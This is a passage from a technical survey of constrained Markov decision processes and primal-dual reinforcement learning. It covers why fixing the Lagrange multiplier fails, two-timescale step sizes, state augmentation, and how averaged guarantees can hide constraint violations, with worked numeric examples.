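An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. So if every solution of the constrained problem is random, the Lagrangian at λ⋆ has at least two maximisers, a random policy that solves the constrained problem and a deterministic one that doesn't. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses this argument to show that the shortcut is "seriously flawed". *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the mistake the scalarization fallacy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by some of the researchers behind the natural policy gradient primal-dual method for CMDPs, calls it "defective" to fix a dual variable, "even the optimal one".

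Szepesvári's example, with numbers from Ding and colleagues, has a left and a right state, and only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or go right, which earns a main reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −1. In the right state, it earns 1 of each reward. It starts in the left state with probability 3/4, and its expected constraint reward must be at least 0. The best policy stays with probability 2/3 when in the left state and earns an expected main reward of 0.5. At λ⋆ = 1, the combined reward for going right is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for staying, so a solver may return either action. Always going right violates the constraint, with an expected constraint reward of −0.5, while always staying satisfies it but earns an expected main reward of only 0.25.

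Raising λ doesn't help in this example, because every λ above 1 makes the agent stay on the left and earn 0.25. By contrast, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write that the solution of the penalised problem converges to that of the constrained problem as λ increases. A large λ can enforce a single constraint, but the agent may lose much of the main reward.

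Such ties are hard to avoid in finite problems. If a problem has one requirement, and it reduces the main reward the agent can achieve, then λ⋆ > 0. Because all the terms in the chain above are equal, λ⋆(V₁(π⋆) − c₁) must be zero, so the optimal policy meets the requirement exactly. If only one policy maximised the Lagrangian, that policy would be deterministic and c₁ would equal its constraint value. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so this can happen for only finitely many values of c₁. At any other value for which the requirement binds, several policies tie.

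### Fixing λ during an inner loop

Paternain and colleagues propose an algorithm that holds λ constant only while a reinforcement learning method maximises the Lagrangian. The algorithm then uses the resulting policy's constraint values to update λ, and the learning method starts again. Chen and colleagues describe two 2019 methods, by Le and others and by Miryoosefi and others, that also find an optimal policy for each new λ. Both methods' error shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds.

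Ties do not disturb the search for λ⋆. If π maximises the Lagrangian at λ, then for any other weights λ′,

d(λ′) ≥ L(π, λ′) = d(λ) + Σ (λ′_i − λ_i)(V_i(π) − c_i).

The surpluses of π therefore define a line (or plane) that touches d at λ and lies on or below it everywhere else. This is enough for a gradient-type method to move towards the minimum, and the inequality holds whichever tied policy the solver returns.

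However, the argument does not produce a usable final policy. In the monitoring problem, the inner loop can return a policy that fails in every round. Ding and colleagues raise this objection to dual descent methods, because the inner solver often returns a deterministic policy.

With one requirement, mixing two tied policies is enough. In the left-right example, the agent can choose between the two policies once, before it starts, picking "always stay" with probability 2/3 and "always go right" with probability 1/3. Its expected constraint value is then 0 and its main reward is 0.5, the best possible. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) also uses an inner layer that solves an ordinary MDP at fixed λ and an outer layer that searches for λ. The paper shows that the inner problem has a deterministic solution for each λ and derives the form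 of the constrained solution separately. With several requirements, the mixture may need more policies, and the algorithm has to find those policies and their proportions.

No practical learner solves the inner problem exactly, but the theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tolerates a small error. Its proof uses the equality d(λ_k) = L(π_k, λ_k), where π_k is the policy in round k. If the inner loop always stops within ε of the maximum, then L(π_k, λ_k) ≥ d(λ_k) − ε. Carrying ε through the rest of the proof lowers the guaranteed main reward from P⋆ − ηB²/2 to P⋆ − ηB²/2 − ε, and the agent still meets the requirements on average. A paper that assumes an exact solution could therefore relax the assumption with a few extra lines. The amount of computation is a bigger drawback, because the algorithm has to solve an entire reinforcement learning problem each time λ changes.

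### Fixing λ only in the analysis

Many algorithms avoid this by updating the policy only once before changing λ. A guarantee for the policy step that assumes a fixed λ does not cover such an algorithm. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), which studies agents that cannot observe the full state, describes its policy step partly through a guarantee of this kind. If λ is constant, repeating the step drives the average gap in combined reward between its policies and the best policy to zero. The paper states this condition explicitly, but its method alternates the policy step with an update of λ, so a guarantee for the whole method needs a further argument.

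A rough calculation shows how much changes in λ can matter. Suppose there is one requirement, the surplus V₁(π) − c₁ always lies between −1 and 1, and each policy step halves the gap to the best value when λ is constant. Ten steps then reduce a gap of 1 to about 0.001. If λ instead moves by 0.01 after each step, the best value and the current policy's value can each change by up to 0.01, so the gap can grow by up to 0.02. Repeatedly halving the gap and adding 0.02 gives a bound that approaches 0.04 instead of zero. Smaller changes in λ lower this limit, which is one reason to update λ slowly.

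Other proofs avoid the false assumption that λ is constant. Chen and colleagues treat the policy step as mirror descent, a method whose standard error bound compares the learner with one fixed policy even as the rewards change from round to round. They update the policy only once each time λ changes and still prove that the error shrinks like log(T)/√T. As Ding and colleagues note, this guarantee applies to a mixture of past policies, so it doesn't ensure that the final policy is good.

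Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss a related mismatch in their own theorem. The policy π(λ_k) maximises an average over an infinitely long run at constant λ_k, but the agent follows it for only T₀ steps before λ changes. They acknowledge in the appendix that unbiased estimates would require infinitely many steps before each change, which no algorithm can carry out. They therefore assume that a long enough epoch makes the sampling error small, and add a condition on how fast the dual function grows away from λ⋆. In their main experiment, though, T₀ is 1, so λ changes at every step and the argument about long epochs does not apply. The method still works, perhaps because the step size of 0.01 limits each change to at most 0.01.

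A proof may safely hold λ at λ⋆ if it uses λ⋆ only for comparison. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves an inequality of this kind, which in the notation used here, for several requirements, reads

V₀(π) − P⋆ ≤ Σ λ⋆_i max(0, c_i − V_i(π)).

The inequality holds for every policy π, so ties do not matter. It limits how much extra main reward a policy can gain by violating the requirements. In the original monitoring problem, an agent that alternates between R₀ and R₁ earns 1/2, which is 1/6 more than P⋆. It misses the second requirement by 1/3, so the inequality allows a gain of up to 1/3. The inequality holds whether or not the algorithm ever trains a policy at λ⋆.

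### When a fixed λ is harmless

Every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆. If only one policy maximises it, that policy must be optimal for the constrained problem, so training at λ⋆ is justified. Anyone who relies on this argument should show that the maximiser is unique.

In a finite discounted problem, one can compute the value of each action under the combined reward at λ⋆. If every state the agent can reach has a single best action, all policies that maximise the combined reward behave the same way. This will rarely happen when a requirement binds, by the argument about deterministic policies. It's more plausible when the requirements don't lower the best achievable reward, in which case λ⋆ can be zero and the ordinary best policy is already safe.

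Continuous actions can also produce a unique maximiser. In the earlier speed example, the agent earned a main reward of a at speed a and a constraint reward of −a². If the constraint reward must be at least −0.25, the fastest acceptable speed is 0.5 and λ⋆ is 1. The Lagrangian a − a² + 0.25 curves downwards and has a single peak at 0.5. Randomising over speeds lowers its average value, so an agent that maximises the Lagrangian solves the constrained problem.

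*ReLOAD* mentions another exception, when the required level is close to the highest or lowest value that any policy can reach. The constrained solution is then close to the best policy for one of the rewards alone. In the left-right example, when the required level rises from 0 to 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25, the best policy stays on the left with probability 0.987 and earns 0.26. Always staying on the left earns almost as much, 0.25. But λ⋆ is still 1 and both actions still tie there, so a solver could return the policy that always goes right. The designer gets the nearly optimal policy of always staying on the left by setting λ above λ⋆.

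An entropy bonus is a more general way to make the best policy unique, provided that the algorithm recomputes λ for the problem with the bonus. Ding and colleagues add an entropy term for the policy and a small quadratic term for λ, and prove that the resulting saddle point is unique. In the monitoring problem with requirements 0.4 and 0.2, an entropy bonus with weight 0.1 (using natural logarithms) moves the optimal weights from (1, 1) to about (0.894, 0.858). At the new weights, the unique best policy spends 0.4 of its time in R₁ and 0.2 in R₂, as required. However, the weights have to be accurate. Rounding them to 0.89 and 0.86 reduces the share in R₁ to 0.38, and a smaller bonus makes the policy even more sensitive to such errors. A larger bonus makes it less sensitive but may lower the main reward. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, the regularised method met the constraint but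 converged to a slightly lower reward than their unregularised one.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) may be another case. Its Lagrangian for training language models includes a regularisation parameter β in the reward part. If β controls the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, and each response counts as a single action, the objective is strictly concave in the policy and every λ has only one best policy. The dual variable must again be optimal for the problem that includes the penalty.

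An author can also check directly whether the trained policy π is optimal. It is optimal if it maximises the Lagrangian at some λ, meets every requirement, and has no surplus on any requirement whose weight is positive. The weighted surplus is then zero, so V₀(π) = L(π, λ) = d(λ) ≥ P⋆, and no policy that meets the requirements can exceed P⋆. This test does not require uniqueness, but in practice estimation error makes each condition approximate.

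### Giving the policy λ as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state augmentation, which treats the weights λ as part of the state, so the agent learns a single policy π(s, λ) for different weights. During training, the algorithm samples pairs of states and weights and uses any standard method to maximise the combined reward for those weights, without updating λ by the constraint rule. During execution, λ starts at zero. The agent follows π(s, λ) for an epoch, and then the usual rule raises or lowers each weight according to the observed shortfall.

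This works because the changing weights record past deficits. As long as no weight reaches zero, λ_i is proportional to the total deficit on requirement i so far. This is why the agent kept switching regions in the earlier worked rounds. Switching in response to past deficits replaces the randomness that a fixed policy would need, and the method never has to identify the right policy among those that tie at λ⋆.

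An ordinary primal-dual method also switches if it keeps running, but it has to relearn its policy each time. In one run of the monitoring problem, λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The weight kept growing during the delay, which made the temporary violations larger. The augmented policy has already learned what to do at each weight, so it can switch as soon as λ₁ passes 1.

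In a test of the method in a larger environment, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. This is good evidence that one policy can learn to respond to many different weights. But the requirements added up to only half the agent's time, and the main reward was zero everywhere, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when the requirements are tight or compete with another objective.

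The same idea extends to teams. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025) trained five robots to patrol six regions, again with a main reward of zero. Each robot keeps its own estimate of the weights λ and exchanges single-bit messages with its neighbours over an unreliable network. The paper proves that the team meets its requirements with probability one, to within an arbitrarily small error margin. Agorio and colleagues deliberately keep λ from converging, because at the optimal weights a robot could stay in one region and still maximise the Lagrangian.

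State augmentation replaces the assumption of a fixed λ with practical demands. The training weights have to cover the range the agent will meet in use, which may be wide if the margin of strict feasibility is small. After deployment, the agent also has to keep measuring its constraint rewards and updating λ. The guarantee is still for the long-run average, so an agent may neglect a region for an entire epoch. This might be acceptable for a routine patrol, but not when a temporary violation causes damage.

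To get a single policy without running λ, one could try averaging the policies the agent used. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a formula for this and claim that the average has the same long-run behaviour. Taken literally, the formula averages action probabilities, which causes the same problem as for the robot with two corridors. Suppose that in the original monitoring problem, the agent spends two thirds of its epochs returning to R₀ every other step, a sixth staying in R₁ and a sixth staying in R₂. With long epochs, it spends a third of its time in each region. If the policy that stays in R₁ leaves R₂ immediately, and vice versa, the averaged policy leaves each of these two regions with probability 5/6 at each step. It then spends about 45% of its time in R₀ and only 27% in each of R₁ and R₂, which violates both requirements. Drawing one of the policies at random and following it for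 a long stretch before drawing again would preserve the correct shares, but it requires storing all the policies.

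## Letting the dual variables change slowly

An algorithm can update λ after every policy step but change it much more slowly than the policy. The usual justification for treating such a λ as nearly constant is two-timescale stochastic approximation, a theory of paired noisy updates that run at different speeds. Borkar (2005) used this theory in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* to analyse a CMDP algorithm that learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its value (the critic).

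### Why a slow λ looks constant

Let a_k be the step size for the policy in round k and b_k the step size for λ. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* states the standard conditions:

- Σ a_k = Σ b_k = ∞;
- Σ (a_k² + b_k²) < ∞;
- b_k / a_k → 0.

Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the policy and λ can move as far as they need to from a bad start. A step of size a_k adds random error with variance proportional to a_k², so if the squares have a finite sum, the total variance of the error still to come shrinks to zero. The last condition makes λ change slowly relative to the policy.

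For example, a_k = 1/k^0.6 and b_k = 1/k meet all three conditions. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Measure time by the policy's steps, so that one unit of policy time is a run of rounds whose a_k add up to 1. Around round 100,000, this takes about 1,000 rounds.
2. If the shortfall is at most 1, λ moves by at most 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 in those rounds. Around round 1,000,000, one unit takes about 4,000 rounds and λ moves by at most 0.004.
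3. The movement of λ per unit of policy time therefore tends to zero. In the limit, the policy climbs the gradient of the Lagrangian as if λ were constant, and approaches a resting point θ(λ).
4. On the slower timescale of λ, the policy is always close to θ(λ), so the proof can substitute θ(λ) for the current policy in the λ update. If θ(λ) maximises the Lagrangian, this update is gradient descent on the dual function d.

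The last step uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics, which also appears in Borkar's analysis. When λ_i changes slightly, the best policy may change too, but the change in policy has no first-order effect on the maximised Lagrangian. The slope of d with respect to λ_i is therefore the surplus V_i − c_i at the current best policy.

The proof in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* condenses the first three steps into the remark that "we can assume" λ is constant. The step-size conditions support this assumption, so it is better than simply fixing λ. But it concerns the limit and doesn't establish how many rounds the algorithm needs.

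### What else the proofs assume

The convergence theorem in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* needs more than the step-size conditions:

- **Bounded iterates.** The algorithm keeps the policy parameters in a bounded set and caps λ, but a later lemma removes the cap. Something else must then keep λ bounded. In the earlier speed example, where only a speed of zero was acceptable, λ would rise forever.
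- **Bounded noise.** The errors in the estimated gradients must not be too large.
- **Acceptable local optima.** A gradient method may stop at a local optimum. The paper therefore assumes that every local minimum of the constraint cost satisfies the constraint. Its authors acknowledge that otherwise the algorithm may settle on a policy that violates it.
- **A suitable critic.** The critic must learn faster still, on a third timescale. It estimates a discounted penalty in place of the true constraint, so the paper also assumes that every local minimum of this penalty satisfies the true constraint. For a robot with a limit on average torque, applying no torque at all minimises both.

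The argument also requires θ(λ) to be a single point that moves continuously with λ. Suppose a wireless controller must keep average connectivity at 0.9 or more. Policy A carries 0.7 units of traffic with connectivity 0.8, and policy B carries 0.5 units with connectivity 1. The learner only adjusts the probability p of using A. The Lagrangian is 0.5 + 0.2p + λ(0.1 − 0.2p), and the solution is p = 0.5 and λ = 1, with 0.6 units of traffic. The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, where λ is supposed to settle, every p is equally good, so θ(λ) is not a single point there and jumps as λ crosses 1.

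Let x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 1 be the distances from the solution. If the algorithm updates both at once, a round changes x to x − 0.2·a_k·y and y to y + 0.2·b_k·x. This map multiplies areas by 1 + 0.04·a_k·b_k, which is more than 1, so it can't draw all nearby starting points towards the solution. Slowing λ down only makes the swings in p wider relative to those in λ. With a_k = 1/k^0.6 and b_k = 1/k, λ converges to 1, but unless the algorithm starts exactly at the solution, the swings in p grow until p moves all the way between 0 and 1.

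*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* claims that the policy converges too, but this example meets the listed conditions of its theorem and the policy does not converge. The standard two-timescale theorem avoids the problem by requiring θ(λ) to be unique and to vary smoothly with λ. This requirement is strong here because ties at λ⋆ are normal in finite problems with a binding constraint.

### Constant step sizes in practice

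The experiments in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* do not follow the paper's step-size conditions. On a grid-world task, the learning rates are 0.001 for the policy and 0.000025 for λ, a constant ratio of 40 to 1. On six simulated robots, the ratio starts at 600 to 1, and each reduction lowers the rate for λ by one part in a billion, so a million reductions lower it by only 0.1%. The critic's nominal learning rate is half the policy's, although the theorem requires the critic to be fastest.

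The algorithm still works fairly well. Three of the six robots finished within the 25% limit on average torque, and the others finished at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. But with a constant ratio, the movement of λ per unit of policy time no longer vanishes, so the policy can lag behind.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also used constant step sizes, 0.025 for the policy and 0.0025 for λ, in their primal-dual run on the monitoring problem. The run lasted 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each, and the policy switched only near rollout 390,000, about 8,000 rollouts after λ₁ had passed 1. The delay is partly because staying in R₁ is worth only λ₁ − 1 more per step than being in R₀, so the gradient is weak just after λ₁ passes 1.

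If the agent stayed out of R₁ throughout the delay, it would miss about 2,700 rollouts' worth of required time there. Lowering the step size for λ would give the policy more time to catch up, but λ₁ would also take longer to rise and fall, so the agent would neglect R₁ for longer each time. The requirements still hold on average over the run, and the usual guarantees cover only that average.

### How an average can hide violations

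Suppose the wireless controller alternates between A and B for 1,000 rounds of training. Its average connectivity is exactly 0.9 and its average traffic is 0.6, the best possible. A theorem about averages would report no error at all. But the controller violated the requirement by 0.1 in each of 500 rounds:

Σ (c − V₁(π_t)) = 0, whereas Σ max(0, c − V₁(π_t)) = 50.

Whether the final policy is acceptable depends on whether training happens to stop at A or B. The differences in traffic cancel in the same way, because A carries 0.1 units more than the best acceptable policy and B carries 0.1 units less.

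Müller and colleagues call this the cancellation of errors. They distinguish weak regret, which adds up signed errors over training, from strong regret, which adds up only the positive ones. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives examples where only the strong measure makes sense, because a later period of extra caution doesn't undo the effects of earlier violations. Violations in a power grid can cause mechanical or thermal stress that accumulates, and a few severe violations in automated anaesthesia may do irreversible harm.

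The method of Müller and colleagues avoids cancellation by using an augmented Lagrangian. In the notation used here, each round's policy approximately maximises

V₀(π) − (1/(2η)) Σ max(0, λ_i + η(c_i − V_i(π)))².

Squaring penalizes large violations disproportionately, which breaks the ties at λ⋆. In the wireless example with η = 10 and λ = 0, the best choice is p = 1. The shortfall of 0.1 raises λ to 1. The objective is then 0.5 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which has a single peak at p = 0.5, so the learner reaches the solution in the second round and λ stays at 1.

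This stronger guarantee requires the designer to supply a strictly safe policy with a known margin, and it also requires more computation. Each round's problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because the objective isn't linear in the occupation measure. Müller and colleagues solve it through a sequence of ordinary MDPs, and they bound the number of MDPs by a quantity proportional to η divided by the permitted error. They raise η in proportion to k^2.5, where k counts episodes after pre-training, and lower the permitted error at the same rate, so the bound grows like k⁵ and doubling k multiplies it by 32. They also report that earlier methods by Efroni and others avoid cancellation with linear programming, which can require a lot of computation when there are many states and actions.

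### One step size for the policy and λ

Ding and colleagues also object that the guarantees for two-timescale methods cover only the limit, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow and constraint violations can be large at any finite time. They add that the two step sizes are hard to tune, and propose two algorithms that update the policy and λ together with the same constant step size.

A plain primal-dual method with a single step size would not be enough. In the wireless example with both step sizes at 0.5, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per round, so the distance doubles in about 140 rounds.

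Their regularised method adds the entropy and quadratic terms described earlier, which give the Lagrangian a unique saddle point. If η is the step size and τ the weight on these terms, a measure Φ of squared distance from this saddle point satisfies

Φ after t rounds ≤ e^(−ητt) · (initial Φ) + (a constant) · η/τ.

A small τ keeps the regularised solution close to the original one, but the second term is small only if η/τ is also small. Ding and colleagues choose τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴ for a permitted error ε. The second term is then of order ε². The exponential term takes about 1/(ητ) = 1/ε⁶ rounds to become negligible, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of rounds by about 64.

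Instead of requiring λ to change slowly, the method requires strict feasibility with a margin that the designer knows, because the margin sets the cap on λ. It also gives every action a small minimum probability. Ding and colleagues say that the method doesn't need a starting distribution that covers every state, but the comparison table of Lu and colleagues lists coverage as one of the method's assumptions. The corollary that states the rate mentions only strict feasibility.

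Each update of their optimistic method first moves the policy and λ to a predicted point using the previous round's gradients. It then measures the gradients at that point and uses them to take the real step from the original point. In the wireless example with step size 0.5, the squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per round instead of growing by 1%, so the distance halves in about 140 rounds.

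The proven convergence is much faster, taking about log²(1/ε) rounds. But the theorem assumes that all optimal policies share the same state visit frequencies, and that the agent may start in any state. The speed also depends on a constant that contains the cube of the smallest starting probability. With 100 equally likely starting states, this factor alone is one millionth, so the number of rounds may still be very large.

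### A safety margin that shrinks

Ding and colleagues also show that slightly tightening the constraint can entirely remove the final policy's violation. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens the constraint throughout training, in an environment whose transition probabilities and rewards the agent has to learn. In episode t, it aims for c_i + m_t instead of c_i, where the margin m_t shrinks over time.

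The step size is t^(−5/6), and both the margin and the regularisation weight shrink like t^(−1/6), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor in the margin. This step size satisfies the first two conditions of the two-timescale argument, but λ and the policy both use it, so the ratio of their step sizes is always 1 instead of tending to zero.

The proof bounds the violation in episode t by max(0, e_t − m_t), where m_t is the margin and e_t combines the errors from optimisation, regularisation and estimating the environment. The initial error shrinks like t^(−1/2) and the error from taking finite steps like t^(−1/3), but the estimation and regularisation errors shrink only like t^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. If the margin shrinks no faster than the slowest of these errors and has a large enough constant, it eventually exceeds their sum and the violations stop. The total violation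 is therefore nearly constant in the number of episodes T, even when safe episodes aren't allowed to offset unsafe ones.

This lowers the agent's reward, because each episode's margin makes it more cautious than necessary. The total reward lost, again without cancellation, grows like T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, the loss over a million episodes is 100,000, compared with 1,000 at the √T rate of Müller and colleagues.

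The nearly constant violation may also be very large. Early in training, the margin can be larger than any policy could achieve, so the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode until the margin is small enough. The bound on the number of these episodes contains H⁹, where H is the number of steps per episode, and H⁹ is about two million for H = 5.

Zuo and colleagues test FlexDOME with H = 5 and 20 states, but they multiply the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value is too conservative. FlexDOME then keeps violations near zero while two competing methods oscillate, and removing the regularisation causes severe oscillations. Zuo and colleagues say these results "fully corroborate" the theory. The experiments support the regularisation, but with such a small margin they hardly test the mechanism in the proof.

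FlexDOME does not need a known safe policy, but it requires the strict-feasibility margin C, or a lower bound on it, because it restricts λ to between 0 and 4H/C. A separate theorem shows that, with constant parameters and a step size proportional to ε³, the final policy has a reward within order ε of the best and no violation after about 1/ε⁴ iterations, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Making λ slow by a known amount

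Lu and colleagues start from the inner-loop method mentioned earlier, which uses an entropy bonus and needs about 1/ε² policy updates. They replace the inner loop with a single policy step and prove a rate of about 1/ε⁵.

Their proof keeps track of the gap between the current policy and the best regularised policy for the current λ. With one policy step per round,

new gap ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) · (old gap + a term proportional to the change in λ).

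For a discount factor γ of 0.99, the factor is 0.995. If the term for the change in λ equals δ in every round, the gap can settle at up to 199δ, so λ has to change very little. Lu and colleagues set the step size for λ proportional to ε⁴ and the policy's step size proportional to 1/ε, so the ratio of the first to the second is of order ε⁵. In effect, they keep the slow λ of the two-timescale argument but specify how slow it must be and prove a result for a finite number of rounds.

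λ can change faster if the algorithm first solves the initial policy problem accurately. Once the policy is close to its target, each policy step roughly squares the gap and multiplies the result by γ/(1 − γ). This factor is 99 when γ = 0.99, so the gap shrinks only if it is already below about 0.01, including what the change in λ adds to it. With an accurate start, the step size for λ can be proportional to ε^2.5, which gives the rate of 1/ε^3.5 mentioned earlier. Two policy steps per round improve the rate to 1/ε^2.75, and three to 1/ε^2.375.

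All of these results require strict feasibility, and the cap on λ again depends on the margin. The main theorems also assume that the algorithm can compute each policy's value exactly, although an appendix covers inexact values.

After the last update of λ, the algorithm fixes λ, solves the regularised policy problem afresh, and returns that solution instead of the policy from its last training round. This is sound because the entropy bonus makes the best policy unique. Ding and colleagues consider guarantees that cover only the returned policy weaker than their own, which cover the policies in the training sequence once enough rounds have passed. The difference doesn't matter much for an agent that trains in a simulator, where only the final policy has to be safe. But a robot that learns while it works has to run the intermediate policies too, and the theorems of Lu and colleagues don't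 guarantee that those policies meet the requirements.

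## Assuming that every policy settles into a stable long-run pattern

When λ changes, the policy takes time to adjust, and the agent then takes time to reach the states that the new policy visits in the long run. If a robot's new policy is to stay in another room, the robot first has to get there, and the rewards it collects on the way are a poor estimate of the new policy's long-run average. Average-reward theorems assume either that this delay causes no error or that there is a limit on how long it lasts.

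### Measuring a long-run average over a short epoch

The sampling assumption in Theorem 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues concerns the average reward that the algorithm measures over an epoch of T₀ steps. In epoch k, with weights λ_k, it requires that

E( (1/T₀) Σ r_i(s_t, a_t) | λ_k ) = V_i(π(λ_k)).

The equation holds if the agent's state at the start of the epoch already follows the stationary distribution of the policy it is about to use. Usually, though, the starting state results from the previous policy.

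Suppose there are two states, 0 and 1, and under the current policy the agent switches between them with probability 0.01 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in state 1. If it starts in state 0, the probability that it is in state 1 after t steps is 0.5(1 − 0.98ᵗ). Averaging this probability over an epoch gives the expected value of the share of time in state 1 that the algorithm measures.

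| Epoch length T₀ | Expected measured share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.4975 | 0.0025 |

For long epochs the error is 25/T₀. Starting in state 0 reduces the agent's total time in state 1 by 25 steps, and a longer epoch spreads this loss over more steps. If the requirement is 0.4 and T₀ is 100, the algorithm will tend to raise λ even though the policy comfortably meets the requirement. Starting in state 1 produces the opposite error, so the errors would cancel over many epochs if the policy stayed constant. But the algorithm changes λ in response to each measurement, and the policy may change before the errors cancel.

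### Where the proof uses unbiased measurements

Surprisingly, the link between λ and the requirements does not depend on the quality of the estimates. If λ starts at zero, the update rule implies that after K epochs

average shortfall on requirement i ≤ λ_i / (ηK).

This holds because the requirement concerns the rewards the agent actually collected, which are the ones the update uses. For example, if η is 0.01 and a weight stands at 5 after 200,000 one-step epochs, the average shortfall is at most 0.0025. The agent therefore meets every requirement in the long run unless some weight keeps growing in proportion to K.

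The proof relies on unbiased measurements to rule out such growth. If the measurements are unbiased, the expected measured surplus is a slope of the dual function d, so the average update moves λ closer to λ⋆ when it is far away. The proof also uses the assumption to bound the main reward, because the agent's expected combined reward in an epoch then equals d(λ_k), which is at least P⋆.

Biased measurements can make the conclusion false. Suppose a corridor of ten places separates two rooms, R₁ and R₂. The agent moves one place per step, may stay in either room, and must spend at least a third of its time in each. The main reward is zero. A policy that seldom leaves either room spends nearly half its time in each, so it is strictly safe, with a margin of almost 1/6. The policy that maximises the combined reward goes to the room with the larger weight and stays there.

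With T₀ = 1, the algorithm updates λ at every step. While the agent walks along the corridor, both weights rise equally. Once it has spent a step or two in R₁, λ₁ falls below λ₂ and the agent turns back. It ends up spending about three steps in each room (the exact number depends on how it breaks ties) and ten steps on each walk between them. Its share of time in each room stays at 3/26, or about 12%, while both weights grow without limit. A smaller step size does not help, because it scales every change in λ by the same factor. But with T₀ = 100, the agent spends at least 89 steps of each epoch in the room it is heading for, which gives each room about 45% of its time.

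### The repair in the appendix

In Appendix B, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replace unbiased sampling with the two assumptions mentioned earlier. In full, they are:

- **Long enough epochs.** For any permitted errors ε and β, there is an epoch length T₀ for which the expected measured rewards are within ε of their long-run values, and the expected measured combined reward is within β of its long-run value.
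- **Growth of the dual function.** For some positive η and ε, every λ beyond a certain distance from λ⋆ satisfies (g + v)·(λ − λ⋆) ≥ ηB²/2, where g is any slope of d at λ, v is any error of length at most ε, and B is the bound on the distance between rewards and their required levels.

The growth condition ensures that a λ far from λ⋆ still moves back towards it on average, even when sampling errors distort the measured slope. The paper describes the condition as requiring d to grow faster than linearly, and as stronger than convexity but weaker than strong convexity.

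The condition is less demanding than this suggests, because strict feasibility already implies it whenever ε is smaller than the margin C. Since d is convex, g·(λ − λ⋆) is at least d(λ) − P⋆. The strictly safe policy π† gives d(λ) ≥ V₀(π†) + C Σ λ_i, as in the earlier bound on the dual variables. The error v can subtract at most ε times the distance from λ to λ⋆, which is no more than ε Σ λ_i plus a constant. Together,

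(g + v)·(λ − λ⋆) ≥ (C − ε) Σ λ_i − a constant,

and this exceeds any fixed level once the weights are large enough.

Epochs should therefore be long enough to keep the sampling error below the margin. In the corridor example with T₀ = 100, an agent that has to change rooms measures 0.89 instead of 1. This error of 0.11 is below the margin of almost 1/6. With T₀ = 1, the error can be 1. In the two-state example, a margin of 0.1 requires more than 250 steps per epoch, and a margin of 0.01 requires more than 2,500.

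With the new assumptions, the agent still meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, but the bound on the main reward drops from P⋆ − ηB²/2 to P⋆ − ηB²/2 − β. The main text states that this version has "the same guarantees", which is correct for the requirements but not for the main reward.

The extra loss β is small if epochs are long, but the necessary length depends on λ, because λ multiplies measurement errors in the combined reward. In an earlier example with a margin of 0.01, the optimal λ was 50. With that value, the error in the two-state example becomes 1,250/T₀, so reducing β to 0.01 takes 125,000 steps per epoch. A run of 200,000 steps would then update λ only once.

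The repaired theorem still excludes environments where a policy that the algorithm uses has two recurrent sets with different rewards, because the measured average has to approach the same value from every starting state. It allows cycles, since an agent that alternates between two states spends exactly half of any even number of steps in each.

### A success with one-step epochs

In the earlier experiment with four regions of a square, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues set T₀ to 1. An agent outside a region measures zero for that region whatever policy it has just adopted. The unbiasedness assumption therefore fails, and the errors are far too large for the repaired version to apply. All 100 runs still met the requirements. If 3% of runs failed on average, 100 runs would all succeed only about one time in 20, so this is good evidence that the trained agent rarely fails in this environment.

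The experiment shows that the conclusion can hold without the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption was true. The corridor example shows that whether the conclusion holds without it depends on the environment. The small step size of 0.01 cannot fully explain the experiment's success, because the corridor agent fails at every step size. The agent may succeed because it crosses the square quickly and its requirements add up to only half its time, which leaves plenty of time for travel. The trained policy may also vary smoothly with λ, so the agent may not turn round as soon as one weight overtakes another. Repeating the runs with slower movement or longer epochs would help to separate these explanations.

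The experiment cannot test the loss β at all, because with a main reward of zero any behaviour satisfies the bound.

### Mixing and hitting times

Many other average-reward theorems assume that the chain is ergodic under every policy. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, analyse several algorithms under this assumption. Their primal-dual algorithm is model-free, meaning that it improves the policy without estimating the transition probabilities. Its analysis uses two quantities:

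- The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which, from any start, the state probabilities differ from the stationary ones by at most 1/4 (adding up the differences over all states).
- The hitting time t_hit is 1 divided by the smallest stationary probability, or the average number of steps between visits to the least-visited state.

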